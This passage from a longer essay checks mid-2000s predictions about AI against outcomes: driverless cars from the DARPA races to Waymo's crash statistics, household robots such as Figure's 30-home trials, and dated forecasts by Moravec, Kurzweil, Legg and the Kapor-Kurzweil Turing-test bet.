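In March 2004, the year the book came out, DARPA offered $1 million for a vehicle that could drive itself about 140 miles across the Mojave Desert. No vehicle finished, and the best got just over seven miles. When DARPA repeated the race in October 2005, five vehicles finished, including Stanford's, and all but one of the 23 starters went farther than the best vehicle had the year before.

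November 2007 is a better date for when driverless cars refuted the 2003 paper than the desert race Susskind chose, which had no oncoming traffic. That month, three years after the book appeared, DARPA held a race on the streets of a disused air base in California. The cars had to obey traffic laws for about 60 miles among other vehicles, some with human drivers. One qualifying test required them to turn left across oncoming traffic, which was almost exactly Levy and Murnane's example. Six of the 11 finalists completed the race.

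Google hired several people from the winning teams and started its own project in 2009. Its founders chose ten 100-mile routes around the San Francisco Bay Area, including some of the city's steepest and narrowest streets. A run did not count if the person behind the wheel took over or touched the brakes. Naughton, quoting The New Yorker, writes that the team took a year and a half to complete all ten.

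It took much longer for cars to carry passengers with nobody ready to take over. In October 2015 Steve Mahan, who is blind, rode alone through Austin, Texas, in one of Google's cars. The project became a separate company, Waymo, the next year. In 2019 it began carrying some customers without a driver in Chandler, a suburb of Phoenix. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), from IIHS, a research institute that American insurers fund, dates the service's opening to the public in Phoenix to 2020. That was 13 years after the race on the air base and 16 years after the book. San Francisco followed in 2022, Los Angeles in 2023 and Austin in 2024.

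### What the enthusiasts promised

In 2011 Sebastian Thrun, who had led the Stanford team and then Google's, wrote that Google's cars could "drive anywhere a car can legally drive". Leonard and colleagues also quote Google's co-founder Sergey Brin, who said in 2012 that "you can count on one hand the number of years" until ordinary people could experience this, which meant by 2017.

Morgan Stanley went further. According to The New York Review of Books, it forecast in 2013 that cars would be completely autonomous by some time between 2018 and 2022, and that autonomous cars would have taken over the whole market by 2026. Chris Urmson, who ran Google's project, hoped to finish by 2020 so that his sons would never need driving licences, according to 99% Invisible's *Johnnycab (Automation Paradox, pt. 2)*. On other occasions he said it might take three years or thirty. In April 2019 Elon Musk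 announced that Tesla would have a million robot taxis on the road in 2020, but it had none that year.

Thrun's own figures show a gap in reliability that the promises left out. At about the time of Morgan Stanley's forecast, he said Google's car could drive about 50,000 miles on freeways without a major mistake. By the comparison Naughton quotes, the average American driver went roughly 250,000 miles between crashes. Not every mistake would have caused a crash, but the car needed to become several times more reliable, and on city streets as well as freeways. The remaining mistakes came from situations too rare for developers to encounter often in testing.

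Google could not sell a partly automated version either. In 2013 it tried a system that drove on freeways while a person supervised. Leonard and colleagues recount that one supervisor, alone in the car, fell asleep for 27 minutes at 60 miles an hour. Google concluded that people could not supervise a system that almost never required them to step in, and decided to remove the driver altogether. The car then had to handle everything on its route before it could carry paying passengers without a driver.

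Rodney Brooks, the roboticist who built Cog, was the best-known cautious expert. On 1 January 2018 he published dated predictions, which he has reviewed every year since. *Predictions Scorecard, 2021 January 01* (Brooks, 2021) compared them with 21 industry forecasts from a 2017 list. Twelve of the 21 dates had already passed, and none of the forecasts had come true.

Brooks's short-term predictions did well. He expected no major American city to have a driverless taxi service before 2022, even one with fixed stops and limits on weather and hours, and he didn't expect such services to reach ten major cities before 2025. By the end of 2024, Waymo's public service had reached only four. He refused to count Waymo's 2020 service in Chandler because it was in a suburb and relied on staff who watched the cars remotely.

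He was too pessimistic about the longer term. He did not expect a service that picks people up and drops them off wherever they like, even within a limited part of a major city, before 2032. Waymo offers this in several cities, with small differences such as stopping round the corner when there is no room at the door. He could object that the cars get help from remote staff, but otherwise he was wrong by at least six years. Leonard and colleagues predicted in July 2020 that fully driverless cars would be restricted to limited regions and climates for at least another decade, which still looks about right.

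### Are the cars safer than people?

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271 million miles with nobody at the wheel. Waymo calculates that they were in 82% fewer crashes that injured someone than human drivers would have been over the same distance (0.67 per million miles against 3.77), and 95% fewer that caused serious injury or death. These figures include every such crash between a Waymo car and another vehicle or person, whoever was at fault.

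Waymo made the comparison itself, though it used legally required crash reports that other researchers can check. It took the human rate from police records of ordinary cars in the same cities, leaving out freeways. Waymo then gave more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most, since a busy centre has more crashes than a quiet suburb. It also raised the human rate to allow for the 32% of injury crashes that people never report to the police. Without that increase, the reduction would still be about 74%.

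Crashes between vehicles at intersections show the largest difference in numbers. Human drivers would have had about 404 that caused injuries, and Waymo's cars had 15. The difference was much smaller for rear-end crashes, with 88 against an expected 169, and a careful car can't do much to avoid being hit from behind.

IIHS reached a similar result independently. Its researchers looked only at crashes serious enough for an ordinary driver to report, over about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. Waymo's cars had 68% fewer of these crashes than human drivers, and 81% fewer crashes with injuries. The overall reduction ranged from 76% in Phoenix to 35% in San Francisco, but in Austin the cars had 4% more crashes than human drivers, though over few miles. IIHS could not make this comparison for Waymo's competitors because they don't publish how far their cars drive.

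None of this shows that a driverless car would be safer everywhere. Analysts object that the data come only from city roads Waymo had already mapped (Quartz, 2026). Deaths are also too rare to compare with much confidence. American roads have about 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles, so people driving as far as Waymo's cars would have had only about three deaths.

### Remote staff and rare situations

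Level 5, the top level of the engineers' standard scale of automation, describes a car that can drive anywhere a person can. IIHS notes that no such car exists. Waymo's cars are Level 4, which means they need no driver but work only under certain conditions, including within a mapped area.

Waymo's cars also have human help. In 2020 the company would not tell reporters how many cars each remote worker watched, which made Brooks suspect that they watched only one car each. Waymo has since said that these workers answer questions when a car is unsure, for example about which lane is open, while the car keeps driving itself. The service still depends on people for some of the judgements that are hardest to automate.

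Levy and Murnane listed a traffic policeman among the things a driver has to deal with in a left turn. In 2020 Leonard and colleagues still counted recognising traffic police as an unsolved problem, along with snow and ice. Police directing traffic are rare on any one trip, and what they want a driver to do depends on the situation. But at half a million rides a week, something that happens once in a million rides comes up about every two weeks. Waymo has issued several recalls since 2024 to correct its software.

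Levy and Murnane could point out that they made an exception for highly structured situations, and that a mapped city is more structured than an unknown one. Autor and colleagues had cited the economist Herbert Simon's observation that controlling a machine's surroundings can substitute for flexibility, and Waymo's maps do some of that. But a map covers only things that stay put, and the oncoming cars, cyclists and pedestrians that made the left turn so hard are as unpredictable for a driverless car as for a human driver.

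Their claim was correct in 2004, and for the next ten years it was a better guide than Google or Morgan Stanley. But they were wrong about the obstacle. If the problem had been that nobody could write down the rules, progress would have had to wait until someone worked out what drivers know. Instead, it depended on better sensors, more data and learning methods, and years of testing for rare events.

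Truck driving, the job in Autor and colleagues' table, has changed less than taxi driving, and nearly all trucks still have drivers. In May 2025 Aurora, which Urmson co-founded after leaving Google, began hauling freight between Dallas and Houston with nobody in the driver's seat. Within weeks it put an observer there at the request of the truck's manufacturer, but the computer still did the driving. Legal writing and medical diagnosis, which the same table listed as work that computers would help people do, have changed faster. Language models now draft contracts and suggest diagnoses for anyone who asks.

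## Why is housework still hard for robots?

A robot that does housework has to lift, bend or wipe things without damaging them, whereas a driverless car mostly has to avoid touching anything. The sceptics of the mid-2000s have been right about this kind of work for much longer than they were about vision or driving. In October 2026 no robot could reliably do a household's laundry from start to finish, as Wai-keung Fung, a roboticist at Cardiff Metropolitan University, wrote in The Conversation's *Humanoid robots can sprint and box* (2026). That job includes carrying the basket, sorting the clothes, loading and emptying the machine, hanging the clothes up to dry, folding and ironing.

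### What Kassan, Moravec and Gates expected

Kassan summed up the history of computer-controlled robots as grand visions, promising early results, "a half-century of stagnation and disappointment" and more grand promises. His main example was Cog, the humanoid that Brooks's group at MIT started building in 1992. The group wanted Cog to show the intelligence of a six-month-old baby, and later that of a two-year-old. Kassan wrote that it never reached the first goal. He also thought the plan was confused, because a two-year-old can grow into an adult only because it already has a whole human brain. A robot that copied everything a two-year-old does would still be doing the same things ten years later.

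Other roboticists said their machines had reached the level of insects. Kassan replied that few people know how complicated insect behaviour is, and that the claim would prove little even if it were true. He estimated that matching the neurons in a human cortex would take three million cockroach brains, and he thought joining them together would produce nothing cleverer than a colony of cockroaches. He assumed 10,000 neurons per insect, which is far too low (a fruit fly has about 140,000), but his argument doesn't depend on the number.

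"Stagnation" was a poor description of mobile robots, since five driverless vehicles had crossed the Mojave Desert the year before, but it fit robots with hands better. Heinrich Ernst had a computer-controlled arm stacking blocks at MIT in 1961. According to *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* (Brooks, 2025), the gripper with two parallel fingers dates from the mid-1960s and is still the most common robot hand.

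Moravec had explained this pattern, now called Moravec's paradox, in a 1988 book. Animals' ability to see and move evolved over hundreds of millions of years, and large parts of the human brain now handle these tasks without conscious effort. Abstract reasoning is "a new trick, perhaps less than 100 thousand years old". People do it slowly and notice the strain, so they think chess is hard and picking up a chess piece is easy, although picking up the piece may need much more computation. Moravec was an optimist, and in 1997 he predicted that computer hardware would match the human brain in the 2020s. Kassan's objection, that nobody had the programs, also applied to robots.

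Bill Gates disagreed in a January 2007 Scientific American article, "A Robot in Every Home", which compared the robot business to the personal computer business of the mid-1970s. He expected robots to become a nearly universal part of daily life, but gave no date. Most home robots since then have been vacuums or lawn mowers. *Where Autonomy Works* (Rivière and Denain, 2026) puts the combined market for these at $10 billion.

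### From one towel to thirty homes

In 2010 a robot at the University of California, Berkeley, folded towels it had never seen before. It lifted each one, turned it in front of its cameras to find the corners, and folded it on a table. It succeeded in all 50 attempts at folding a single towel, but took more than 20 minutes per attempt on average.

Rivière and Denain, who work with the research institute Epoch AI, reviewed what robots could do without human control as of February 2026.

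| Chore | How far robots had got by February 2026 |
|---|---|
| Fold basic laundry | One company's robots folded 95% of T-shirts and shorts correctly, and 75% of harder items such as jeans |
| Tidy a bedroom | Robots made beds and put clothes away in unfamiliar homes, but often not at the first try |
| Clean a kitchen | Robots did separate parts of the job, and none did all of it |
| Take out the rubbish | No robot had removed a bag from an indoor bin or tied it |
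| Water plants | Robots spilled water and poured it onto leaves |
| Cook simple meals | Robots fried meat and made a sandwich, but none had made pasta or a salad |

Robots did best when they repeated one simple job. Machines from DYNA Robotics folded more than 200,000 towels for ten commercial customers in three months, and 99% of the towels were good enough. But towels for a commercial laundry are nearly all alike and arrive at the same table every day.

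Some robots also depended on people to control them. 1X sells a humanoid called Neo for $20,000, or $500 a month. A video showed it watering plants, but Rivière and Denain concluded that it was apparently not acting on its own. After running cleaning robots on campuses and in offices for six months, Loki Robotics said that staff had to take remote control in many unusual situations.

The most informative test so far took place in September 2026. Adcock (2026), the chief executive of the humanoid robot company Figure, announced that the company had rented 30 homes in the San Francisco Bay Area and sent in robots that had never been there. The robots, running Figure's new model, Helix 2.5, had to put 13 to 15 scattered toys in a basket, fold four towels and put them in a basket, or make a bed. A trial counted as a success only if the robot finished the whole job without a person having to step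 in for safety.

PyTorchKR's *Helix 2.5, 처음 보는 30개 집에서 집안일을 수행한 휴머노이드 모델* (2026), a detailed account on a Korean programmers' forum, gives the results from Figure's own chart. Figure also trained a comparison model the same way but without Index, its large collection of recorded human behaviour.

| Chore | Helix 2.5 | Same model without Index |
|---|---|---|
| Fold four towels | 87 of 140 (62%) | 12 of 140 (9%) |
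| Put away all the toys | 56 of 140 (40%) | 7 of 140 (5%) |
| Make the bed | 94 of 140 (67%) | 16 of 140 (11%) |
| All three | 237 of 420 (56%) | 35 of 420 (8%) |

Figure rounds the last number up to 9% in its text. The company called the test "zero-shot", which usually means a model has had no training for the task. Here it means only that the homes, toys, towels and bedding were new. Figure had trained the robots for these three chores in other places, and it used a separate version of the model for each chore. The Chinese technology magazine GeekPark also said that the rented homes still looked rather like 30 well-lit show flats (*Figure AI 宣称找到了机器人版 scaling law，同行却说它其实根本不会泛化*, 2026).

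Even so, this was a big change from the previous model, Helix 02, which Figure had to train on data from the place where the robot would work. The technology site ifanr reports in *Figure 让机器人第一次空手进陌生人家* (2026) that Helix 2.5 did as well in the 30 unfamiliar homes as Helix 02 had in one familiar home, with half as much data on the chores themselves.

Speed has improved more than reliability since 2010. In one of Figure's videos, the robot folded four towels in just over five minutes, according to the Chinese site Zhidx in *Figure新模型来了，零样本走进30个陌生家庭干家务，验证人机转换Scaling Law* (2026). That is more than 15 times as fast as the Berkeley robot. But the Berkeley robot folded 50 single towels without a failure, while Figure's failed in more than a third of its four-towel trials. The tests were very different, though. The Berkeley robot would have failed every time under Figure's limit of three minutes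 per towel.

### How small errors add up

A 56% success rate sounds as if the robot gets nearly half of everything wrong, but it doesn't. If a chore has *n* steps, each with the same chance *p* of going right, and a mistake in one step doesn't affect the others, then

chance of finishing the chore = *p*^*n*

If a robot finishes 56% of ten-step chores, it gets each step right about 94.4% of the time, because 0.944^10 is about 0.56. To finish 99% of them, it would need to get each step right 99.9% of the time. Its error rate per step would have to fall from 5.6% to 0.1%, a factor of more than fifty.

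Of Figure's three chores, tidying had the lowest score, but it also had the most parts. A 40% success rate with 14 toys implies about 94% per toy, while 62% with four towels implies about 89% per towel. Toys were therefore probably the easiest objects to handle, and tidying went badly because there were so many of them.

The steps are not really independent, because a cramped bedroom can make every one of them harder. When that happens, failures cluster in a few homes. According to GeekPark, the robots succeeded at least sometimes in all 30 homes.

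A robot that notices its mistakes can succeed much more often than the formula predicts. If it always gets one more try at a failed step, with the same chance of success, its success rate per step rises from 94.4% to 99.7%, and it completes a ten-step chore 97% of the time. Figure's robot already does some of this. Zhidx describes it missing the last toy on the floor, changing its angle and trying again. The 56% therefore includes some successful retries, and the remaining failures are those the robot did not notice or could not correct in time. Some mistakes, such as breaking a glass, cannot be fixed by trying again.

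One good video is weak evidence that a robot is reliable. In a demonstration of Helix 02, a robot unloaded and reloaded a dishwasher in 61 consecutive actions without help. The Decoder's *figure ai shows robot that really puts its hip into dishwasher duty* pointed out that Figure had published no error rate and had not said how many attempts the footage took. By the calculation above, a robot that got each action right 94.4% of the time would complete all 61 in about one attempt out of 34.

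A household robot that did five chores a day with a 56% success rate would fail at about two of them daily, which would make it a nuisance. At 99%, it would fail about once every three weeks and be useful. Tony Zhao, whose company Sunday Robotics also makes a household robot, objected to Figure's result on these grounds, saying that useful work requires both generalisation and reliability. His company's robot had folded 778 of 785 garments, or 99.1%. GeekPark warns against comparing this directly with Figure's 62%, since each of Figure's trials involved four towels. A robot that folded each garment with 99.1% reliability would still fold four in a row 96% of the time, but the two companies also used different items and rules.

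### Why running is easier than folding

Humanoid robots can now run, box and play football. At the World Humanoid Robot Games in Beijing in 2026, Tiangong Ultra ran 100 metres in 8.64 seconds, almost a second faster than Usain Bolt's world record. Fung argues that handling laundry is a better test of whether such robots are ready for everyday life. A running track is predictable, but a shirt may be inside out or tangled with trousers, and it changes shape as soon as the robot lifts one corner.

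A wooden block can rest on any of its six sides, but a towel can crumple in countless ways. Figure's *Helix Learns to Fold Laundry* adds that cloth has no single correct place to grip, and that a slight slip of one finger can make it bunch up or fall.

Moving around also tolerates larger errors than handling objects does. Rivière and Denain note that a robot can be 10 centimetres off course when it crosses a room, but not when it reaches for a glass. They found that delivery and underwater inspection robots were already earning money, while most robots that handle objects were still in laboratories. The main exception was in warehouses, where robots pick up thousands of kinds of item. But a company can arrange a warehouse to suit its robots, and few people would want to arrange their living rooms that way.

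Simulation also helps robots learn to run. A computer can calculate fairly accurately how stiff legs push against a flat floor, so a simulated robot can fall thousands of times and learn from each fall. Contact between soft fingers and soft cloth is much harder to simulate accurately.

The result for whole-body movement would have surprised Kassan. Figure's *Introducing Helix 02* describes a network that keeps the robot balanced and moving naturally, and that replaced 109,504 lines of hand-written code. Figure trained the network on more than 1,000 hours of human movement and by trial and error in simulation.

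### Too little data about movement

Developers of language models could start with text already on the web, but nobody had recorded nearly as much of what people do with their hands all day. Figure gives this as its reason for building Index, according to Tencent Technology in *Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务”*.

Robot models have far less training data than language models. At 250 words a minute, one person would need 1.8 billion hours to read the roughly 27 trillion words in Qwen3's training text. For the robot model *RDT2* (2026), people using a hand-held device recorded more than 10,000 hours of demonstrations, which is a lot for robotics. Index is growing much faster, by about 35 minutes of recordings every second. At that rate it gains 10,000 hours in under five hours, but would need almost a century to reach 1.8 billion. An hour of video isn't equivalent to an hour of reading, so the comparison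 is only rough.

Several experiments support this explanation. Figure's two models had the same design and the same training for the three chores, so the rise from 8% to 56% must come from Index. In April 2025 Physical Intelligence, a robotics company, compared its model π0.5 with versions that were each trained without one kind of data. With familiar kinds of object, the full model succeeded 83% of the time, and the version trained without recordings from robots in many other homes succeeded 57% of the time. Leaving out pictures and text from the web hardly mattered with familiar objects, but the robot then went for the correct unfamiliar object 80% of the time instead of 94%. General knowledge from the web evidently helps a robot recognise what it should pick up.

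Robot-learning researchers expect success to keep rising with data, as it did for language models. To test this, Figure trained models on one, two, four and eight portions of Index. Each doubling reduced the model's error in predicting the robot's next movement, and Figure predicted the fourth result very accurately from the first three. However, the experiment didn't measure whether robots finished chores. Figure has published chore results for only two amounts of Index, none and all of it, which are too few to fit a reliable curve. Errors also add up over a chore, so a steady improvement in predicted movements could produce slow gains in finished chores at first and fast ones later.

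Nikolai Ensslen, who is also developing humanoid robots, drew the opposite conclusion from the same numbers. He praised Figure for publishing them but said they prove that a system trained to imitate cannot generalise, because a system that generalises would succeed every time in a new place. That standard is too strict, since people also fail at things in unfamiliar kitchens. A model that finishes over half of its chores in homes it has never seen has learned something it can use elsewhere.

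### Brooks on touch

Brooks thinks companies are collecting the wrong kind of data. Figure had announced that it would train robots on video of people doing chores, and Tesla was reportedly moving to the same method. He called it "pure fantasy thinking" to expect humanoids to take over people's manual work within decades. He has a business interest, since his company makes wheeled warehouse robots and investors had asked him why it bothered making them. But he has built robots for some fifty years, and he gives his reasons in detail.

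He accepts that learning from data transformed speech recognition, image recognition and language. In each case, he argues, engineers first converted the raw signal into a form that suits human senses. Speech programs usually begin by splitting sound into frequency bands, a technique that grew out of research into which parts of a voice telephone lines have to carry. The design of convolutional networks goes back to studies of the brains of cats and monkeys. Language models divide text into common words and parts of words. Nobody has a comparable way to record touch, store it and play it back.

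People depend heavily on touch. A hand has about 17,000 receptors that respond to light pressure, roughly 1,000 of them in each fingertip. Brooks describes two videos from Roland Johansson's laboratory in Sweden. In the first, a woman takes a match from a box and lights it in seven seconds. In the second, her fingertips have been numbed, and she fumbles with the matches, fails to pick up one that has fallen on the table, and takes about four times as long.

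Brooks also quotes his colleague Benjie Holson, who has listed what is missing when people train robots by remote control. The operator cannot feel force at the robot's wrists, can do little with its fingers except open and close them, and feels nothing through them. Movements are accurate to perhaps one to three centimetres. Holson points out that folding towels and T-shirts requires none of the missing abilities, so success with towels is little evidence that a robot could manage buttons. He proposed harder challenges, such as hanging up a shirt with one sleeve inside out, or cleaning peanut butter off the robot's own hand.

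The weakest part of Brooks's argument is about raw signals. Since about 2020, image networks without convolution have matched those with it when trained on enough pictures, so a lot of data can make up for a less suitable design. The match experiment is also weaker evidence than Brooks suggests. The woman did light the match, and she had learned to handle matches with working fingertips before suddenly losing the feeling in them. As one of his readers commented, a machine that learns from the start with other senses may find other ways to do the task. Rivière and Denain think a household robot could be five times slower than a person and still be worth having, if it worked while its owner was out.

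Another reader asked whether people had said the same about learning language from text alone. Brooks himself writes that language models succeeded at that. But text describes much of what people know about the world, while video shows where a hand went and gives only indirect evidence of how hard it was squeezing.

Later results partly support both sides. In the months after Brooks's essay, Physical Intelligence tried some of Holson's challenges, and its robots succeeded about 52% of the time on average. One robot turned a key in a lock, which Holson had called extremely hard without a sense of force. It worked at about a fifth of human speed, and probably only with the locks it had trained on. Figure put touch sensors in its robot's fingertips and cameras in its palms. It reported that these let Helix 02 do things that were not possible before, such as picking out individual pills. If so,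 Brooks was right that touch matters, though Figure, which he had criticised, soon added it.

How much robots can learn from video alone may depend on whether a task involves contact. Figure's *Project Go-Big* reports the first result from the company's video plan, a robot that learned to walk to a named place in a cluttered home only from recordings of people. This result supports the distinction between moving around and handling things, and doesn't refute Brooks.

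Brooks's clearest forecast was that humanoids with even minimal dexterity would not be used profitably until after September 2035, more than ten years away. That may already have proved wrong in factories. Rivière and Denain report that the Chinese battery maker CATL uses humanoids to plug flexible cables into battery packs, and that the company claims they work at human speed with 99% reliability. If those robots earn more than they cost, Brooks was wrong by about ten years, though plugging in one kind of cable is a much narrower task than housework.

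### Hands, prices and breakages

Some of the difficulty is mechanical. Brooks writes that nobody has made jointed fingers strong and durable enough for real industrial work. Robot prices also won't fall as fast as computer chip prices did, because a robot that lifts a full laundry basket can't shrink to a thousandth of its size. In a passage quoted by Wladawsky-Berger (2025), Brooks guesses that today's machines may be about four times as large as they need to be, so prices might eventually fall to a quarter of their current level.

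Price is not why most homes lack robots today. The robot model that folded towels at Berkeley sold for about $400,000, while 1X's Neo costs about $20,000. Rivière and Denain think a robot that could fold laundry and clean with more than 90% reliability would find a large market at that price.

In about 2008, a Stanford robot called PR1 tidied a living room while a person controlled it remotely. Its arms and grippers were good enough for the job, but it lacked the software to decide what to do with them. Kassan's complaint that the programs did not exist was therefore correct for chores like this one. Threading a needle or doing up a button may also require better hands and sensors.

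Mistakes also do more damage in a kitchen than on a screen. An AI agent that writes code can run it, read the error message and try again within seconds. If a robot drops a glass, the glass is broken and the pieces may endanger a child or a dog. Rivière and Denain point out that in cooking, a step done too late can ruin the meal even if the robot does it perfectly. Robots therefore need to be more reliable, and learning by trial and error is slower and more expensive for them.

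Walking adds another danger. Most humanoids balance by using powerful motors to correct each wobble, so if one falls, its legs may be moving fast. Doubling a robot's height, width and depth multiplies its weight by eight, and Brooks calculates that its motors then need at least eight times as much energy. Small humanoids may be safe to stand beside, but he advises people to stay three metres away from a full-sized one that is walking. This is a good argument against legs in a crowded home, but a weaker one against household robots in general, since wheels would avoid most of the problem. Brooks expects many robots to have wheels instead of legs, though people will still call them humanoids.

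### Did evolution's head start matter?

The availability of data and the accuracy of simulations are better predictors of how hard a skill is for machines than its evolutionary age. If Moravec's explanation were complete, the skills evolution has worked on longest would be the hardest for machines. But animals have been seeing for more than 500 million years and walking on land for more than 350 million, and computers can already recognise a cat and robots can outrun a champion sprinter. People have had cloth for perhaps tens of thousands of years, and robots still struggle to fold it.

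Evolution explains people's surprise at how hard grasping is for robots better than it explains the difficulty itself. It made grasping effortless for people, so they didn't notice how much it involved and didn't expect robots to fail at it. Evolution may also explain part of the difficulty with cloth, because folding relies on touch and grip control, which evolved long before people made cloth.

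The improvement from Index suggests that robots can also gain the head start by learning from recordings of human movement, much as language models did from text.

Kassan gave no date, but a reader in 2006 would have taken him to mean that no robot would do general housework for a long time. Twenty years later, none does. His reasons have held up less well, because he thought robots needed programs that nobody knew how to write, and developers now train networks to do much of what those programs would have done. He was right that faster computers would not be enough on their own, though training the networks required them.

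Brooks made more specific, dated predictions in 2018. He predicted that no lab would demonstrate a robot that could get around almost any American home, including its steps and clutter, before 2026. He counts such a prediction as accurate if the event doesn't happen before the date he gave. Figure's robots worked in 30 homes in 2026, the first year he allowed, but this did not show that they could manage stairs. He also predicted that dexterous robot hands would not be generally available before 2030, which is just over three years away.

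## Did the optimists of the same years predict better?

Optimists also made many bad forecasts, such as Lenat's for Cyc and Brin's for driverless cars, so the sceptics' failures don't by themselves show that scepticism was a mistake. The same three questions apply to the optimists: whether the capability arrived, when it did, and whether the stated reason was sound. A few of them, who based their forecasts on the growth of computing power, came much closer to the right decade than Kassan or Aaronson. But most of these few were wrong about how machines would gain the capabilities, and some of their success was probably luck.

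### Four dated forecasts

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer, popularised the idea of the singularity and gave dates for it in a 1993 essay. Moravec's forecast comes from a 1997 article, and Kurzweil made his at AI@50. Shane Legg, who co-founded DeepMind in 2010, was a little-known researcher in London when he published his forecast. *Halloween nightmare scenario, early 2020's* (Wood, 2009) describes an October 2009 talk in which Legg presented a scenario for the early 2020s to an audience of 50.

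| Forecast | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Vinge, 1993: would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence came before 2005 or after 2030 | Open. Machines outdo people in some fields, including much of mathematics, but not at housework |
| Moravec, 1997: cheap hardware to match the human brain in the 2020s | Correct, if his estimate of the brain is right |
| Kurzweil, 2006: an AI able to pass the Turing test within 25 years | Achieved in short conversations, but not yet in the long ones he had bet on |
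| Legg, 2009: human-level AI most likely in 2025, with a 90% chance of a date between 2018 and 2036 | Open. Legg says it has not arrived |

Legg's forecast is the most useful to score because he gave a range and explained it. In *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING* (2009), he wrote that for ten years he had been predicting human-level AI in 2025, and that his average was now 2028. He also predicted that sceptics would deny human-level AI had arrived when it did.

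By September 2026, Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and Jensen Huang, who runs Nvidia, had both said that artificial general intelligence (AI about as capable as a person in every area) was already here, citing the model GPT-6 Astra. According to 凤凰网's *DeepMind联合创始人警告：AI能力不能跑在安全前面* (2026), a Chinese account of a Financial Times report, Legg answered that Astra did not seem to meet even OpenAI's own definition, the ability to do most economically valuable mental work. He still gave a 50% chance of a "minimal AGI" by 2028. He could have claimed that his forecast had come true early, and because he didn't, he is a more credible judge of it than most forecasters are of their own.

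His smaller predictions were about two years too early. He expected the fastest supercomputer to reach 10^18 calculations per second by 2020, and one did in 2022. At the end of 2011 he predicted an impressive "proto-AGI" within eight years, a single system that had learned basic vision, hearing, movement and language. The first good candidate was DeepMind's Gato in 2022, which could caption pictures, chat, play video games and stack blocks with a robot arm, though it did not process sound.

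### How many of Kurzweil's predictions for 2009 came true?

Four forecasts are too few to measure anyone's skill. Kurzweil's 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* offers a much larger sample, because it describes the world of 2009 in detail. Armstrong and colleagues split this description into 172 statements and recruited nine volunteers to judge them. Each volunteer received the statements in random order and judged as many as they liked, with a minimum of ten; one judged all 172. The volunteers counted a statement as true if it had come true by 2011, and Armstrong and colleagues stressed in the instructions that it had to be useful to someone making plans in 1999.

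The volunteers made 531 judgements. They rated 27% of the statements true, 15% weakly true, 14% weakly false and 32% false, and could not classify the remaining 11%. By these ratings, Kurzweil was right a little over 40% of the time. Volunteers on another website were harsher and rated 57% false or weakly false, but that check was neither randomised nor blind.

Armstrong and colleagues called 42% impressive. Many of the statements were specific and would fail if one detail was wrong, so a coin toss is the wrong comparison for that figure. For example, Kurzweil wrote that people would be harvesting unused computing power on the internet to create virtual supercomputers with the hardware capacity of a human brain. Volunteers did lend their idle computers to scientific projects, but a reader could reasonably mark the sentence true or false, depending on how much computing power they think a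 brain has. Armstrong and colleagues admitted that it is very hard to tell afterwards how surprising a prediction was at the time. They also had no list of equal length from a sceptic, so the score does not show that Kurzweil predicted better than someone who expected little to change.

Kurzweil rated his own record much higher. Reviews he commissioned credited him with 102 of 108 predictions (94%) and 127 of 147 (86%). Armstrong and colleagues concluded that his method of extending trends in computing deserved more attention than his personal judgement, since he did not seem to learn from misses such as his prediction that most text would come from dictation.

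### Kapor's bet with Kurzweil

In 2002 Mitch Kapor, the founder of the software company Lotus, bet Kurzweil that no computer would pass the Turing test by the end of 2029. The $20,000 stake goes to a charity the winner chooses.

Kurzweil (2002), in *A wager on the Turing test*, sets out the rules. Three judges each spend two hours typing messages to each of four candidates, one computer and three people, which makes 24 hours of interviews. All the candidates may invent a life story. The computer has to pass two tests:

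1. At least two of the three judges must decide that it is human.
2. The judges also rank the candidates from least to most human. The computer's median rank must equal or beat that of at least two of the three people.

The second test is stricter than it looks. Without ties, the computer passes a trial only if it ranks in the top two of the four candidates, so even a computer that the judges could not tell from a person would have a 50% chance. Ties would raise this somewhat. A session consists of at least three such trials, but the rules don't specify how many the computer has to pass.

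Kapor (2002), in *Why I Think I Will Win*, argued much as Dreyfus did that people have bodies, senses and feelings, and that a computer without them could not fool "a smart judge bent on exposing it". Kurzweil expected machines to acquire much of their knowledge by reading scanned books, but Kapor replied that most human knowledge is tacit and comes from experience, so it "will not be found in books". He also pointed to the field's long record of over-optimism, and warned that the brain's resemblance to a computer was only a metaphor and that science tends to outgrow such metaphors. One of his earlier examples, the heart as a pump, is still in use. He allowed that a machine might win the quiz show Jeopardy!, which IBM's Watson did in 2011, or get a perfect score on a college entrance exam.

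In *Response to Mitchell Kapor's "Why I Think I Will Win"*, Kurzweil agreed that people are embodied but said machines would have bodies too, real or virtual, so both he and Kapor expected bodies to matter. Kurzweil mainly proposed scanning the brain and copying its methods. A smaller part of his proposal, having machines learn from text, is the part that worked.

Nobody has yet run the full test with a leading language model, but shorter tests have supported Kurzweil's prediction. UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* describes experiments in which nearly 500 people chatted with a person and a program at the same time, then decided which was which. They picked GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time when the researchers had told it to play a particular character. Without those instructions, they picked it only 36% of the time, so it could act like a person but couldn't work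 out how to do so on its own.

A later test in Finland gave a similar result in a language with far fewer speakers. In *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026), the judges' final answers were right in 17 of 36 games and wrong in 16, and the judges could not decide in the other three. The researchers had predicted that the judges would do better than chance.

These results refute Kapor's reasoning for ordinary conversation, since programs without a body or feelings fooled people who were trying to catch them. They do not settle the bet, because the American conversations lasted only five minutes, or 15 in a repeat of the experiment. A judge with two hours can return to an earlier answer, change the subject many times and wait for a slip. When the organisers of a 2014 contest announced that a chatbot called Eugene Goostman had passed a Turing test, Kurzweil posted a transcript to show how poor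 the chatbot was instead of claiming victory. *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014) reports that he expected a long period of dubious claims. As of late 2025, the 525 forecasters who answered *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test* (Barnett, 2020) on the forecasting site Metaculus together gave Kurzweil an 85% chance of winning.

### From computing power to a date

Moravec's 1997 article shows most clearly how the optimists arrived at the 2020s. The calculation has four steps:

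1. **Measure a part of the nervous system that engineers understand.** The retina, at the back of the eye, detects edges and movement at about a million points, roughly ten times a second. A robot vision program needs about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina takes 10^6 × 10 × 100 = 10^9 instructions per second.
2. **Scale up to the whole brain.** The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so it needs about 10^14 instructions per second.
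3. **Compare this with a computer of the day.** A good desktop computer in 1998 could perform very roughly 10^9 instructions per second, so computers had to become 100,000 times as fast. That is about 16.6 doublings.
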